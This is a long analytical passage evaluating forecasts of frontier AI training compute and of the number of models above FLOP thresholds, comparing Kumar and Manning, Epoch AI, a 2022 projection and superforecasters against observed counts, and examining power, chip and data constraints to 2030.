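Kumar and Manning also chose the model's settings using data from the years they tested. The allocation gradient sets how much compute goes to small models, and they took its range from data for 2017 to 2023. They based the range for the largest model's share of training compute on the same period, which includes GPT-3's 46% and a low of 15% in 2022. Ranges chosen to span the values from 2020 to 2023 should produce intervals that contain the actual counts for those years. A proper backtest would set the ranges using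 only data from 2017 to 2019, but three years of data are hardly enough to set a range.

The forecast for 2025 onwards also uses a setting that the retrodiction did not test. For past years, Kumar and Manning sampled the largest model's share evenly between 5% and 50%. For future years, they kept those limits but favoured lower values, because they expected more developers to train models near the frontier. Lower shares produce more models, so with even sampling the median forecast of models above 10^25 FLOP for the end of 2028 falls from 165 to 137.

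The retrodiction supports the allocation rule. The median equals the observed count in five of the six fixed-threshold cells for 2022 and 2023, and in the sixth it is 22 against an observed 19. One rule with a narrow range of gradients reproduced the counts across three orders of magnitude while the industry was changing quickly. A rule that failed this in-sample check would have been useless for forecasting.

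### Counts for the end of 2025

Kumar and Manning published in April 2025 and Epoch AI in May, so the end of 2025 is the first date at which either forecast can be tested against new data. The table compares the forecasts for the end of 2025 and the end of 2026 with the number of publicly known models. Epoch AI's figures are for the start of the following year, and its range for the end of 2026 runs from its conservative scenario to its aggressive one.

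| Threshold and date | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | Epoch AI, median (scenario range) | Publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, end of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | – | 33 by mid-2025, plus up to 22 uncertain |
| 10^26 FLOP, end of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 | 2 to 4 |
| 10^25 FLOP, end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | – | No reliable count |
| 10^26 FLOP, end of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | About 30 (10–80) | No reliable count |

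The figure of 33 comes from Epoch AI's list, whose newest models date from May 2025. About 21 of them came out before 2025 and 12 in the first five months of that year. Extrapolating that pace gives a total of about 50 by December, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 45. The 33 models released by May already exceed the interval's lower end of 32, so the forecast is unlikely to prove too high at this threshold. It could still prove too low, because Epoch AI names another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but cannot rule out. Adding all of them to the extrapolated 50 would give 72, above the top of the interval.

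Many of the listed models are also close to the threshold. Of the 25 with a numerical estimate, 12 are at or below 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. When developers publish too little to calculate compute directly, Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores, using the relation between scores and compute in models where it knows both. It tested this method by holding out models with known compute, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In two of the seven comparisons, the estimate was above the threshold when the actual compute was below it. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for a Llama-3 model that used 6.3 × 10^24.

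Other entries depend on judgment. The developer of Inflection-2.5 reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI put the figure at 10^25 FLOP because the model outperforms its predecessor, which used that much. The list also includes OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, although Epoch AI thinks each was probably built on an existing frontier model. Epoch AI's own forecast counts only new training runs, so it might leave them out.

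The list has only two models above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. It estimates OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 from benchmark scores. If that estimate is too low by an error of average size, GPT-4.5 is also above the threshold. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to a California law that uses the same threshold, names OpenAI and xAI as the only developers publicly known to have passed it, which implies that the second model is OpenAI's, not Anthropic's. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October 2025 that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold. With xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the total is between two and four. If xAI made Grok 4 by training Grok-3 further, Epoch AI's forecast would count them as one model.

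A true count of two to four would be at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval and less than half of Epoch AI's median. This is the best evidence so far that either forecast was too high, but the known models give only a lower bound. Epoch AI lists eight models, including o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as above 10^25 FLOP without giving a figure, and some of these could be above 10^26. Developers also released more models in the second half of 2025. Three or four unrecognised models would bring the count to Kumar and Manning's median.

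Even a perfect count for 2025 would do little to test the assumptions that most affect later forecasts. Assuming that more compute goes to small models more than doubles Kumar and Manning's median number of models above 10^25 FLOP for 2028, but it raises the median for the end of 2025 only from 45 to 49, with an interval of 36 to 67. By the end of 2026 the medians are 77 and 106, but the intervals still overlap from 70 to 119. A regulator would probably have to wait for the 2027 counts to learn which assumption was closer.

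### Why there is no count for 2026

No reliable count exists for 2026 at either threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 32 new models for the whole year, which is compatible with that report. But Bertuzzi was reporting an expectation in the trade press, which can't be used as an actual count.

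Part of the obstacle is the delay in recording new models. According to *AI Models*, Epoch AI's staff generally add major models within two weeks of release and others during periodic literature reviews. Frontier models should therefore be added quickly, but a model at 10^25 FLOP, now well below the frontier, may be added much later, so the delay affects the count at 10^25 more than the count at 10^26.

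Revisions to the dataset also change the count used to test a forecast. Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, with an interval of 18 to 27. They compared it with an earlier version of Epoch AI's list, which had 24. The later version has about 21 such models released before 2025. Both counts fall within the interval, but a difference of about three models is large relative to the interval's width of nine. Anyone scoring a forecast should choose the dataset version and the counting rule in advance.

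Missing compute figures are the most serious problem, and waiting won't solve it. Epoch AI's summary of findings lists no run larger than Grok 4, more plausibly because of secrecy than because a year passed without larger runs. The usual substitute, estimating compute from benchmark scores, works badly for recent models, where it is most needed. Most frontier models are now reasoning models, and Epoch AI does not use the method for these because they use extra compute when answering questions and so may score higher than their training compute would suggest. More efficient training methods also make the estimates too high, and correcting for them requires recent models with known compute.

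Hardware gives only a loose estimate of how many large models a laboratory has trained. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2025, up from 103,000 in 2023. A laboratory with a million H100s could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at once. OpenAI could therefore have trained many models above 10^25 FLOP, but the chip estimate doesn't show how many it did train.

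A better outcome measure would add up each model's probability of being above the threshold. Epoch AI grades its compute estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. If the factor of 3 is read as a 90% range, a model with the best grade and an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has about a 56% chance of being above 10^25, so it should add 0.56 to the count instead of 1. The 22 models that Epoch AI left off its list would each add something too. A fair test of the forecasts has to allow for the margin of error in the resulting expected count.

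### Testing the fit and the scenario separately

Even if a good count existed for the end of 2026 and Epoch AI's median forecast proved wrong, that error alone would not establish whether the method was flawed or investment had taken an unexpected path. To find out, the forecaster would have to rerun the model with the inputs that actually occurred.

With invented numbers, let the forecast be 30 models and the actual count 24. The forecaster puts the investment of 2025 and 2026 into the same model, changes nothing else, and gets 20. The ratio of outcome to forecast then splits into two parts:

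24/30 = (24/20) × (20/30).

The first factor, 1.2, is the fitted model's error given the right investment. The second, 0.67, is the effect of assuming the wrong investment. The overall forecast was only 25% too high, partly by luck, because the fitted model tended to predict too few AI models, which offset an overly optimistic investment assumption. Checking only the final count would therefore make both the fitted model and the investment assumption look more accurate than they were.

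The scenarios then need a separate check of whether actual investment fell between the conservative and aggressive paths. This test is weak because almost any outcome would fall between them: Epoch AI's paths for 2030 run from $30 billion to $1 trillion. A result within that range is therefore little evidence for the scenarios unless someone had assigned them probabilities, though a result outside it would be strong evidence against them.

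*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) applied this kind of test to 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Each projection depends on a physical model and an assumed path of forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. The study first compared projected with observed warming over time, and 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. It then compared warming per unit of forcing, which largely removes the effect of wrong assumptions about emissions, and 14 were consistent.

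The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 projection, which had considerably faster warming in its middle scenario than actually occurred. Much of the excess came from the scenario, which assumed too much growth in methane and in chlorofluorocarbons. Governments restricted chlorofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol. The model's fit was good, in that its relation between forcing and temperature was close to the observed one. A compute forecast could fail in the same way if regulation itself slowed growth in the number of models, and Epoch AI says it did not account for this effect.

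The equivalent test for compute would compare the growth of the largest run with the growth of spending on it, instead of with time. This needs investment figures from an independent source. If a tester inferred "actual" investment from compute growth, as Epoch AI did for its historical trend, and put it back into the model, the result would match the actual compute exactly, so even a bad fit would look perfect.

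Records of company spending are independent, but companies do not spend a constant share on their largest training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. With price-performance growing 1.3x a year, OpenAI could buy about 2.3 times as much compute in 2025, and its largest run would have grown by the same factor if its share had stayed constant. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was concentrating on post-training, which follows a model's first long training run on large amounts of data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 analysis which finds that final training runs account for a minority of research compute spending, based on evidence that emerged after the Chinese developers MiniMax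 and Z.ai listed on the stock market.

Whether a tester attributes the forecast error for GPT-5 to the scenario or to the fit depends on how the tester defines investment. Epoch AI's forecast defines it as the hardware cost of the cluster used for the largest training run. If OpenAI used a smaller cluster for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, investment in that sense fell, and the error comes from the scenario. If the tester instead counts the company's total research spending, investment rose, and the error comes from the fit. Either definition is workable, but a tester who picks one after seeing the result can choose which part of the forecast to blame.

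Kumar and Manning's appendices allow a rough test of their forecast under slower compute growth. In the main forecast, total AI compute grows 4.1x a year, but Epoch AI estimates that the global stock tripled in 2025. The lowest growth rate they tried is about 3.7x, which comes from giving the historical trend a weight of only 10%. At that rate, the forecast for the end of 2025 falls from 45 to 41 models above 10^25 FLOP and from 7 to 5 above 10^26. The interval for 10^26 becomes 0 to 8, which contains the two to four known models. Growth of 3x would presumably lower the forecast further. If the low count at 10^26 is real, the assumed growth rate could explain much of it, and the allocation rule may be sound.

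### How many tests an interval needs

Epoch AI's two cutoffs make a partial rolling-origin test. In a full test, the forecaster fits the model to data up to one date, forecasts several years ahead, then moves the cutoff forward a year and repeats until the data run out. Sorting the errors by horizon shows how quickly forecasts get worse. The share of outcomes inside the intervals gives their coverage, which should be near 90% for good 90% intervals.

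One short series provides few independent tests of a forecasting method. Yearly cutoffs from the end of 2014 to the end of 2019 allow six five-year forecasts of compute, for 2019 to 2024. Neighbouring forecasts share four of their five years, so a single surprise such as GPT-3 affects most of them. Only the first and last forecasts cover entirely separate years. Estimating the coverage of a 90% interval to within 5 percentage points (two standard errors) takes about 144 independent tests.

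Coverage also favors wide intervals, since an interval from zero to a thousand models would always contain the true count. The interval score corrects for this by adding a penalty for misses to the interval's width, so lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 points for each model by which the true count falls outside the interval. If the true count above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025 was 2, Kumar and Manning's interval of 3 to 11 scores 8 + 20 = 28, while the interval of 0 to 8 from their slower growth rate scores 8. If the true count was 5, both score 8. One comparison is weak evidence, but scores can be accumulated over many years and thresholds.

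A single technology's record was too short to test a forecasting method, so Farmer and Lafond pooled hindcasts from 53 technologies, with an average of about 120 each. Costs were much more volatile from year to year for some technologies than for others, so the raw errors were not comparable. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the technology's volatility, estimated from the same five yearly changes as the forecast, and adjusted for the forecast horizon. If the random-walk model is right, the rescaled errors should all follow a single distribution and can be tested together.

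That distribution is a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is wider than a normal distribution because five yearly changes give only a rough estimate of volatility. Its middle 90% extends 2.13 units either side of zero, compared with 1.64 for a normal distribution, so an interval that treats the estimated volatility as exact would be about a quarter too narrow. The same caution applies to Kumar and Manning, who say they often had only six data points for setting a parameter's range.

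Overlapping hindcasts are still not independent after pooling. Farmer and Lafond therefore simulated technologies that followed their model exactly, with records as long as the real ones, and ran the whole procedure on them. The spread of the simulated results indicated how far the pooled errors could differ from the theory by chance. Kumar and Manning could use the same method to estimate how often a model with badly calibrated intervals would still hit all 24 cells.

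A forecaster of AI compute could pool data across developers, countries or types of model, or across inputs such as chip prices and the cost of clusters. This would improve the estimate of fit error, since each series has its own scatter and measurement errors. It would help much less with scenarios, because all these series come from the same investment boom and would probably stall together. The technologies Farmer and Lafond studied range from chemicals to solar panels, and their trends did not all speed up or break at the same time. A comparable test for AI investment would need records from other booms, such as railways or telecommunications, and someone would have to judge how similar those booms are to this one.

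## A 2022 projection that put probabilities on the end of the trend

Epoch AI's 2025 forecast doesn't estimate how likely a stall is, but a 2022 analysis for Epoch AI by Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla does. They asked how long the compute of the largest training runs could keep doubling every six months before its growth slowed to the pace of Moore's law. Moore's law strictly concerns the number of transistors on a chip, but here it means a doubling about every 20 months, roughly the rate at which training compute grew before deep learning. Over ten years, the fast rate multiplies compute by about a million and the slow one by 64.

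The 2022 projection called the date when the trend ends the "reversion date". It described three scenarios for that date, gave each a weight, and used them to simulate 10,000 paths of future compute. The resulting interval includes uncertainty about both the fit and when the trend ends. One row of the results can now be checked.

### Why spending cannot outgrow the economy for long

The case for expecting a reversion at all comes from Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, who examined the trend that OpenAI had just published. The argument has five premises:

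1. The compute of the largest AI experiment grows tenfold about once a year.
2. The cost of a unit of computation falls tenfold only every 4 to 12 years.
3. The cost of the largest experiment therefore grows tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
4. The largest experiment so far, AlphaGo Zero, cost about $10 million.
5. Nobody will spend more than about 1% of US GDP, then $200 billion, on one experiment. The Manhattan Project took about that share at its peak and the Apollo programme about half of it. For a private company the limit is nearer $20 billion, the size of Amazon's or Google's research budget at the time.

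An increase from $10 million to $200 billion is 4.3 orders of magnitude, so a government would reach its spending limit in five to six years and a company in about three and a half to four and a half. Specialised chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. Carey's overall range is therefore 3.5 to 10 years. This is an upper bound, because the trend could stop earlier if AI proved less profitable than expected. Once the trend ends, compute could again grow at the rate of Moore's law.

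The third premise contains a small error. Carey subtracts the yearly fall in costs from 0.97, the number of years per tenfold increase, instead of from the growth rate, which is 1/0.97, or 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. Correcting this brings the government's limit forward to between 4.5 and 5.5 years.

The spending ceiling is the most debatable assumption, but growth is so fast that raising the ceiling tenfold extends the trend by little more than a year.

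*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made the same point with cloud prices. It put the cost of a petaFLOPS-day, which is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, at about $450. At that price, a model on OpenAI's trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. The cost would have passed the $13 billion spent on finding the Higgs boson by May 2023, and US GDP by June 2026. If computation per dollar doubled every four years, the cost would pass US GDP in November 2026 instead, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027.

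They also considered constraints other than money. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year, a figure they thought too high. Even with that many chips, a single model on the trend line would have needed all of them for three years by December 2025. They also doubted that developers could keep splitting models across more processors, because processors spend more time passing results to each other as their number grows.

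Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it had not already. They were right about OpenAI's trend, which GPT-3 had already fallen below. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later described compute as growing more slowly since the start of the decade.

But their argument only rules out a particular growth rate and gives little indication of how fast compute will grow afterwards. Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP is about 5.3 million petaFLOPS-days, which the old trend line would have reached in the second half of 2022. xAI reached that level about two and a half years later, on a slower trend that was still multiplying compute by four or five each year.

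### Three scenarios and their weights

Besiroglu and colleagues reran Carey's argument with the six-month doubling time. Costs then rise more slowly, so the limit is further away.

| Scenario | Time for the cost of computation to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialised hardware | Further years of fast growth, from 2022 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | Very few | About 8 | 0.75 |
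| Middle of the road | 7 years | About 3 | About 12 | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | About 6 | About 18 | 0.05 |

Despite their names, the scenarios seem to differ only in hardware. In the bearish one, compute grows by 0.60 orders of magnitude a year and its unit cost falls by 0.08, so spending grows by 0.52 a year, or about 4.2 orders of magnitude in eight years. Spending grows by almost the same total in the other two scenarios, leaving out the extra years from specialised hardware. That total is close to Carey's increase from $10 million to $200 billion, so all three scenarios appear to assume that someone will eventually pay for a training run on the scale of the Manhattan Project. None of them includes investors losing interest halfway, which is the main event in the conservative scenario of Epoch AI's 2025 forecast.

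The maximum budget also matters more here than it did for Carey. At the slower growth rate, changing it tenfold moves the bearish reversion date by about two years and the bullish one by almost three. With the $20 billion limit for a private company, the bearish scenario would allow only about six years of fast growth.

Each scenario is a distribution of reversion dates around its central value. The simulation mixes the three distributions, whereas Kumar and Manning averaged their two growth rates. Each path therefore has a 75% probability of drawing its date from the bearish distribution. The scenario weights are the authors' best guesses, with no derivation, but anyone who disagrees can enter other weights in the published code.

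### From a reversion date to a path of compute

The simulation starts from exponential growth,

C(t) = C(2022) × e^(g*(t − 2022)),

and lets the growth rate g* move from its deep-learning value, g_DL, towards its Moore's law value, g_M:

g* = g_DL^w × g_M^(1−w).

This is a weighted geometric mean. The weight w starts at 1 in 2022 and falls towards 0:

w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2(R − 2022)²)),

where R is the reversion date. The text says that w equals 1/2 at that date. As printed, it equals e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, and doesn't reach 1/2 until 18% more time has passed. For a reversion date of 2030, that is the middle of 2031. Compute is still doubling about every 9.6 months at the "reversion" date itself, roughly twice as fast as under Moore's law. A function that did equal 1/2 at R would lower the 2030 figure by about 0.2 orders of magnitude for a path that reverts that year, and the 2025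 figure by only 0.02.

For each path, the simulation draws a reversion date and two bootstrap samples, one of models from the deep learning era to refit g_DL and one of earlier models to estimate the older growth rate. Besiroglu and colleagues considered the second estimate too noisy, given how well established Moore's law is, so they took its geometric mean with the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time. This halves the estimate's error on a logarithmic scale, though they acknowledge that the extra precision is artificial.

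The printed path formula is ambiguous. Read literally, it multiplies the current growth rate by all the time since 2022, so a slowdown in 2030 would also reduce the growth from 2023. Adding up the growth year by year makes more sense and fits the published medians for 2025 and 2030 better. The next table does this for the central date of each scenario, using doubling times of exactly 6 and 20 months.

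| Reversion date | Growth 2022–2025 (orders of magnitude) | Growth 2022–2030 | Growth 2022–2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.76 | 4.09 | 6.71 |
| 2034 | 1.78 | 4.44 | 8.03 |
| 2040 | 1.80 | 4.64 | 9.20 |
| Never | 1.81 | 4.82 | 10.84 |

The scenarios give almost the same projection for 2025, but their projections differ by about half an order of magnitude for 2030 and by 2.5 orders of magnitude for 2040.

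After reversion, a 20-month doubling may be optimistic. In the bearish scenario, the cost of computation halves only every 3.6 years, so a developer would have to raise its spending by 25% a year to double compute every 20 months, even though spending was supposed to have reached its ceiling. The authors think Moore's law may well break down in the next few decades, in which case growth would be slower than they projected.

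### A range that widens and leans downwards

The analysis gives these figures for the largest training run. The ranges appear to be 95% intervals, like those for its projected dates.

| Year | Median (FLOP) | Range | Distance below the median (orders of magnitude) | Distance above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^25.90 | 10^25.33–10^26.14 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 2030 | 10^28.67 | 10^26.71–10^29.47 | 1.96 | 0.80 |
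| 2040 | 10^32.42 | 10^29.27–10^34.71 | 3.15 | 2.29 |
| 2050 | 10^35.26 | 10^31.78–10^38.86 | 3.48 | 3.60 |

The range grows from a factor of about 6 in 2025 to nearly 600 in 2030. It widens because of error in the fitted growth rate and because paths revert at different dates. The effect of the reversion date builds up quickly, since each year a path that has reverted falls another 0.4 orders of magnitude behind one that hasn't.

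The range for 2025 is lopsided because most paths are still growing at almost the full rate that year, so a later reversion date can raise the projection very little, while an early one can lower it a lot. The low end requires fast growth to have ended within two or three years of 2022, much sooner than the central date of even the bearish scenario. By 2050 the range is no longer lopsided, because paths with a late reversion have had decades to grow beyond the others.

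By a rough estimate, the differences between the scenarios' central dates account for little of the variance in the 2030 projection. If the 2030 range were normal, its standard deviation would be about 0.70 orders of magnitude. The three central dates, with the published weights, give a standard deviation of 0.17, or about 6% of the variance. Error in the fitted growth rate, judging by Sevilla and colleagues' interval for the doubling time, gives about 0.28, or a sixth of the variance. Most of the rest must come from the spread of reversion dates within each scenario. That spread is as much a judgment as the weights are, and it affects the 2030 range more than they do.

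The later rows need some caution. From 2050 to 2080 the published median grows by 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, doubling every 13 months. By then even a path from the bullish scenario should have a doubling time close to 20 months. The simulation must therefore differ in some way from the printed equations, although this barely affects the results for 2025 or 2030.

Besiroglu and colleagues describe the results as "projections, not predictions". They naively extended 70 years of trends to see what they would imply, and did not claim to give their best overall guess about future compute. Much of the interest was in comparing the result with estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. On the median path, compute passes her middle estimate in August 2046, with an interval from 2039 to 2060.

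The caveat is fair for the growth rates, which come from past data, but it is harder to apply to the reversion dates. The 0.75 weight on the bearish scenario is a belief about the future, and readers will reasonably take the interval as a forecast.

### Checking the 2025 row

The projection in the 2025 row was accurate at the start of that year but too low by February. When the year began, Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP (10^25.70), was among the largest known runs, and Epoch AI's data had no model above 10^26, so the record was inside the projected range and close to or a little below the median. Grok-3, released in February, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP (10^26.66), which is more than three times the top of the range and 0.76 orders of magnitude above the median.

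The assumed slowdown explains little of the gap. With a reversion date of 2030, removing the reversion would add about 0.14 orders of magnitude to the 2025 projection if the path formula is read literally, or 0.05 if growth is added up year by year.

The fitted growth rate matters more. A six-month doubling time means growth of 4x a year, while Epoch AI's later estimates for the frontier since 2020 are close to 5x. Over three years, that difference adds up to 0.29 orders of magnitude. The starting level was probably also too low. Working back from the 2025 median gives a largest run of about 1.4 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the start of 2022, while a line through Gemini Ultra with growth of 5x a year gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the same date. This difference accounts for another 0.1 to 0.2 orders of magnitude.

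The remaining 0.2 or so comes from Grok-3 itself, which came out several weeks into the year and was somewhat above the trend line. The simulation doesn't account for this kind of scatter, so its range is a confidence interval for the trend and is too narrow for a single model.

The miss looks smaller when measured in time. A straight line between the published medians reaches Grok-3's level around May 2026, so the model appeared about 15 months early. The same interpolation gives a range of 10^25.6 to 10^26.8 for the start of 2026, which includes the largest run known then, Grok 4 at about 10^26.7. By October 2026 the median path had risen to about 10^26.9, above any run with a public estimate.

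None of this tests the weights on the three scenarios, because their central paths differ by only 0.04 orders of magnitude in 2025 and Grok-3 would have been about equally surprising under each. The outcome does count against the very early reversion dates that produced the low end of the range. Removing the paths with those dates would raise the low end for 2030 and leave the high end almost unchanged.

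### What superforecasters expected

For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, in which 169 people answered forecasting questions about catastrophic risks. Of these, 80 were superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 were experts. One question was how much money would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

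In *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar (2023) report that the median forecast of spending in 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. They calculated from the answers for 2024 and 2050 that the superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, though no one had been asked for a growth rate. The range connects the low forecast for 2024 to the low forecast for 2050, and the high to the high, so it leaves out paths that start low and end high.

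The median forecasts of 31 or 32 superforecasters imply that spending would double every 8.4 years (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*). At that rate, the largest experiment of 2050 would cost about $300 million. The superforecasters expected faster growth at first. Their median for 2030 was $100 million and their 95th percentile was $250 million, according to a comment on Hadshar's personal post, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*. Going from $35 million to $100 million in six years takes growth of about 19% a year.

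The 2024 forecast was probably out of date before the tournament ended. Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar cite Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in August 2022, two months before the forecasters submitted their final answers. OpenAI had not released GPT-4 by then, so the forecasters could not have known this.

By early 2025 the gap was much wider. Epoch AI estimated that the hardware for the largest training run cost about $3 billion. If the chips last three years and the run takes 100 days, the run's share of that cost is about $270 million, excluding electricity and staff. This rough figure is almost eight times the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 and slightly above their 95th percentile for 2030.

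Cotra's error was smaller and in the opposite direction. In 2020 she forecast that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, nearly four times the rough estimate of the actual cost, though she had already lowered her confidence in that forecast in 2022. Her conservative forecast of $300 million was about right.

Converting the superforecasters' answers into compute allows a comparison with the 2022 projection. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $50 million. If price-performance improved 1.3x a year, $35 million would have bought about 10^25.4 FLOP at the end of 2024, near the bottom of the projection's range for 2025. The 2030 median of $100 million would buy about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is below the projection's range for 2030 and less than Grok-3 used in 2025. Extending the trend, even with a slowdown built in, predicted the largest run much better than the superforecasters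 did.

The team notes quoted by Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar help explain why. Some forecasters thought training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Others pointed to cost-cutting at large technology companies, or argued that language models would soon run short of training text. One team cited Carey's post and observed that OpenAI's trend would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, beyond the budget of even the largest companies.

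That observation was correct but a poor reason to expect almost no growth. Spending could fall far short of OpenAI's trend and still double every year. Besiroglu and colleagues started from the same argument by Carey, replaced the growth rate with a newer estimate, and found that fast growth could continue for at least eight more years. Even forecasters who looked at the historical trend could predict too little growth. The model that the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar used for comparison assumed spending growth of 34% to 91% a year, although it drew on a historical estimate of about 3x a year.

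Other forecasters made similar errors. For one date in *What will be the maximum compute*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, the community's median forecast was 17,000 petaFLOPS-days. The result was 321,000, about 19 times as much.

The tournament's wider results were similar. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions that had resolved by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts in the field. But they overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not clearly beat the rule.

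Trend extrapolation had an advantage in that test because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. A forecaster who expects a break in the trend would do better over a period that includes one.

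## Limits of power, chips, money and time on growth to 2030

Even a perfect fit to past training runs does not show how much electricity or investors' money will be available in 2029. The line through seven large models fit closely at the end of 2017 but failed almost immediately. To judge whether growth can last, a forecaster has to find out what produced it and how much more of each input is available.

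### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

The compute of a training run equals the number of chips, times the peak speed of each chip, times the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, times the length of the run. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, their speed and the length of runs for frontier models since 2018. The shares in the table are calculated from the logarithms of the median growth rates.

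| Factor | Growth a year (10th–90th percentile) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x (1.50–1.91) | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x (1.37–1.71) | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x (1.36–1.48) | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x Epoch AI got by fitting training compute directly. The results differ because developers publish different details for different models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year. Epoch AI left out the share of peak speed that chips achieved, which rose about 1.1x a year in the 22 models for which it could estimate it. Among the five largest models at each date, the number of chips accounts for a bigger share of the growth, 48%.

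More chips require money, factories and electricity. Chips can keep getting faster for a while, since a theoretical analysis that Epoch AI cites leaves room for at least a 50-fold improvement in hardware. Run length has much less room to grow, because at 1.53x a year, a 100-day run would become more than two years long within five years. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else sped up, the growth in the table would fall from 3.6x to 2.4x a year.

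### Epoch AI's 2024 feasibility analysis

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year. The largest runs at the time took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and six more years at 4x would bring them to 2 × 10^29. For each possible constraint, Epoch AI estimated the supply in 2030, the share one developer could get, and the largest run this would allow. It assumed runs would last two to nine months.

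| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus (1–5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites (2–45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, so the run needed up to 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Power demand would then rise only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts. If runs still lasted 72 days, as Llama's did, the same compute would need about 17 gigawatts.

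US data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts, and growth of 15% a year would bring this to about 90 by 2030. Other uses would take about 60, leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the leading company would have a third of this and use 80% of its share, or 8 gigawatts, for one training run. Because the 30 gigawatts is the difference between two larger numbers, it is very sensitive to the growth rate. At 10% a year, total capacity would reach 71 gigawatts by 2030 and leave 11 for AI, while at 20% it would reach 119 and leave 59.

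Time limits the supply of power more than money does. Epoch AI estimated that power for a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, even if developers had to pay for new plants. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but new transmission lines take about ten years, and the average wait to connect a plant to the US grid had reached five years.

Epoch AI expected chip production to grow 30% to 100% a year. The bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself. The processors were not scarce, since the two million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, which makes them. In the median projection, one training run could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, about five times what a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs.

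The range for data is the widest, partly because of how compute depends on it. Epoch AI used a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Putting that into C ≈ 6NT gives

C ≈ 0.3T².

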